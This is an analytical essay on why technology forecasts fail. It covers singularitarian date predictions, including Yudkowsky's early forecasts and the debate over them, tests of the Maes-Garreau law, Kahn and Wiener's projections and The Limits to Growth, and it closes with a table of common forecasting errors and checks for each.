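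Luu reached a similar conclusion from a different sample, mostly of well-known futurists. The worst forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject and knew little about the subjects. They did badly whether or not the big ideas were right. Kurzweil, for example, was right that computing would become much cheaper, but he couldn't infer from this whether people wanted to talk to their computers.

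The better forecasters in Luu's sample, such as Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, knew their industry in depth and had learned from past mistakes. But Luu chose them from memory because they had good records, so the comparison is weaker than Tetlock's. Their position may also have helped them more than their knowledge did, since people who run a large software company can partly decide what happens to software.

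Other futurists make this mistake too. Luu's examples include people who expected environmental disaster to explain everything, and the physicist Michio Kaku, who relied heavily on quantum theory and scored 3 per cent. The temptation is stronger for singularitarians because they believe intelligence causes nearly all other progress. If machines can do the thinking, advances in medicine, energy and space travel seem to follow, so the forecaster sees no reason to study each field.

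A hedgehog with the right idea can do better than a fox on a particular question. Moravec's single idea, that machines become more capable as computing gets cheaper, has held up better than many subtler theories about how to build AI. Tetlock's result is a reason to distrust forecasts based on one cause, especially when they cover many fields, but it can't show that the cause is unimportant.

### Naming dates too early

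Yudkowsky's early forecasts are the best-known examples of predictions that failed to come true by their stated dates. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that people would be able to build things atom by atom "no later than 2010", partly because researchers had recently moved single atoms. He recalled a chart that put this at around 2035 and thought Eric Drexler was saying 2013. He also thought somebody would almost certainly misuse the technology, and that it could destroy the planet unless superintelligent machines came first.

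By 2001 he expected his own small institute to build AI that surpassed humans, between 2005 and 2020 and probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute planned a new programming language, Flare, for the purpose.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used these forecasts to argue that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's views on AI more weight than those of others who had long thought about the subject. Yudkowsky was by then almost certain that AI would kill everyone, and Garfinkel saw the same pattern as in 1999, a confident forecast that a new technology would soon bring disaster. He added that Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003 mainly because it overlooked how hard it would be to make AI safe, rather than because the dates were wrong.

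Garfinkel warned readers that he had picked the examples to show a particular bias, and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about an even chance he would later want to correct something in the post.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who works on new and difficult questions. He thought most people with cleaner records had never made a large claim. In his view, readers should allow for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his general direction seriously, because Yudkowsky had noticed the importance of AI risk long before most people.

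Another researcher, Rohin Shah, answered that the exact probability can matter a great deal. Suppose a donor wants to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic only helps in one case out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, preventing it helps in more than half of cases. Ngo replied that the donor shouldn't adopt Yudkowsky's probability without the rest of his views, including his doubts that most work on AI safety would succeed.

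Garfinkel later accepted that he hadn't properly supported the post's conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, but he stood by the claim of bias. Some readers had compared the 1999 forecast to a silly school essay. He replied that few students start an organisation and spend years of their lives acting on such an essay.

Ngo's defence is fairly convincing about ideas but doesn't help much with dates. People can learn from Yudkowsky's reasons for worrying about AI and still add years to any date he gives. Older futurists also gave dates that were too early, as Gordon and Helmer did for their lunar base, but that error had little effect on the rest of their list. Singularitarians expect most other changes to follow from a single event, so an error in its date affects nearly everything else they forecast.

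### Do singularitarians pick dates that would save them?

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology, so he had no obvious reason to wish it would come by 2010. Critics have often accused other singularitarians of predicting that the singularity will come just early enough for them to escape death. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

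In 1993 Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. But Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data.

Kelly tried to repeat the exercise with predictions of the singularity. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. This is a much weaker result, because a 40-year-old would then have sixty years left, and almost any forecast about the next few decades would fall within that time.

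Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Their collection included 95 dated predictions, and they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is about the share one would expect if people had spread their dates evenly over fifty years without thinking about death.

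AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the same data. If people expected AI to arrive near the end of their lives, older people would predict a much shorter wait than younger people. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

These tests count against the law for human-level AI, but Maes had studied predictions about copying a mind into a computer. As AI Impacts points out, that might save a person from death directly, whereas human-level AI might not. Kurzweil's date for unlimited life expectancy, 2029, fits the law fairly well, since he will be 81 then. But in 2001 he gave a date when he would have been 63, so his prediction has moved later as he has grown older.

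Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for another habit, predicting that AI is about twenty years away. That is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough ahead that nobody is likely to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. About a third of the expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Expert predictions were very similar to non-expert ones, and to 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

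Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good therefore each appeared in both groups. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

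Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the predictor's occupation.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Even so, most groups still showed the preference for dates about twenty years away, and the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. Their work may have made them optimistic, or they may have chosen it because they already thought success was near.

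### How the older futurists went wrong

Kahn's surprise-free projections deliberately left out breaks in trends, and those breaks turned out to be important. American growth slowed after 1973, so by 2000 income per head had reached only about $7,500 in 1965 dollars, in the lower half of the range he and Wiener had given. Kahn and Wiener also had no way to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union.

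Luu found an extreme case in Alvin Toffler, who often called a trend important just as it was about to stop. Gerard O'Neill tried to avoid this error by betting against whatever had recently risen most, but Luu thought his forecasts were also poor. A forecaster needs to know why a trend exists to judge whether it will last, and doing the opposite of other futurists doesn't provide that knowledge.

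A surprise-free projection also continues present theories, so it tends to favour whatever experts are excited about at the time. Nuclear excavation is an example. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission blew a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert with a buried bomb. Its engineers hoped to dig harbours and a new canal across Central America the same way. Kahn and Wiener put nuclear excavation and mining on their list in 1967. The Commission was one of the Hudson Institute's clients, which may have made its hopes seem more solid.

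The bomb moved the earth, but it also spread radioactive dust. By 1967 an international treaty banned nuclear explosions that sent such debris across a border. The American government ended the programme in the 1970s without digging a harbour or a canal. Kahn and Wiener could have doubted this forecast from the information they had if they had asked whether people would agree to live near the canal.

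*The Limits to Growth* had nearly the opposite fault, because its model, World3, allowed for too little change. World3 has no prices, so scarcity can't set off the search for new deposits and substitutes that Julian Simon counted on in his bet. In the real economy, for example, telephone companies replaced much of their copper cable with glass fibre. Robert Boyd's note in *Science* had shown how much difference steady invention could make.

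The MIT team later explained that they had treated markets as if they worked instantly. World3 moves capital into mining as soon as resources run down, so they saw no need to model prices. The explanation is reasonable for investment, but it leaves out the search for substitutes, which is what high prices encourage most.

The omission of prices is also a good objection to the standard run, which ends in a shortage of resources, but a much weaker one to the run that ends in pollution. Metals have owners, who can charge more when metals become scarce. Nobody owns the air, so a factory usually pays nothing to pollute it unless a government makes it pay.

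### When sceptics draw the wrong conclusion

Sceptics are wrong to treat a missed date as proof that the event will never happen. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working one might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

A missed date is still some evidence that a technology will never arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 50 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, a 30 per cent chance of arriving later, and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. If it hasn't appeared after twenty years, the chance that it will never arrive doubles to 40 per cent. The sceptic's case is stronger, but the technology is still more likely to arrive than not.

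In 2008 Yudkowsky warned his readers not to conclude from Kurzweil's failures that progress is naturally slow, because that would be another confident forecast with little support. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right. *Futurism's Track Record* makes the stronger claim that educated opinion has nearly always greatly underestimated what technology would eventually do. For example, it says that very few intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level AI was possible, and that many more did by 2014. This change in opinion shows that the early doubts were less secure than they seemed, though it doesn't prove that such AI is possible.

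Critics of *The Limits to Growth* made the same mistake when they declared the book refuted because the world hadn't run out of resources by 2000, although the standard run doesn't turn down until later.

The table sorts the errors by who makes them most often and suggests a check for each.

| Error | Most typical of | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence and detail | Everyone | Kahn and Wiener's innovations, Kurzweil's 2009 | Multiply the chances of the separate details |
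| Confusing ability with use | Everyone | Dictation software, nuclear excavation | Count hours of use or finished products |
| Leaving out what nobody has imagined | Everyone | The web | Widen the range and revise it often |
| Stretching data to fit a curve | Singularitarians | Life expectancy | Plot the whole series |
| Explaining everything with one cause | Singularitarians, and some other futurists | Cheap computing | Ask specialists in each field |
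| Naming dates too early | Singularitarians, and some older futurists | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Keep the old dates on record |
| Choosing a date that saves the forecaster | Nobody, on the evidence about human-level AI | Maes's lost survey | Compare dates with the forecasters' ages |
| Missing a break in a trend | Kahn | The slowdown after 1973 | Ask what caused the trend |
| Trusting fashionable technology | Kahn | Nuclear excavation | Ask who will pay and who will object |
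| Leaving out adaptation | *The Limits to Growth* | Resource shortages in the standard run | Let prices and invention respond |
| Taking a missed date as proof of "never" | Sceptics | The editorial on flight | Ask whether the obstacle is permanent |
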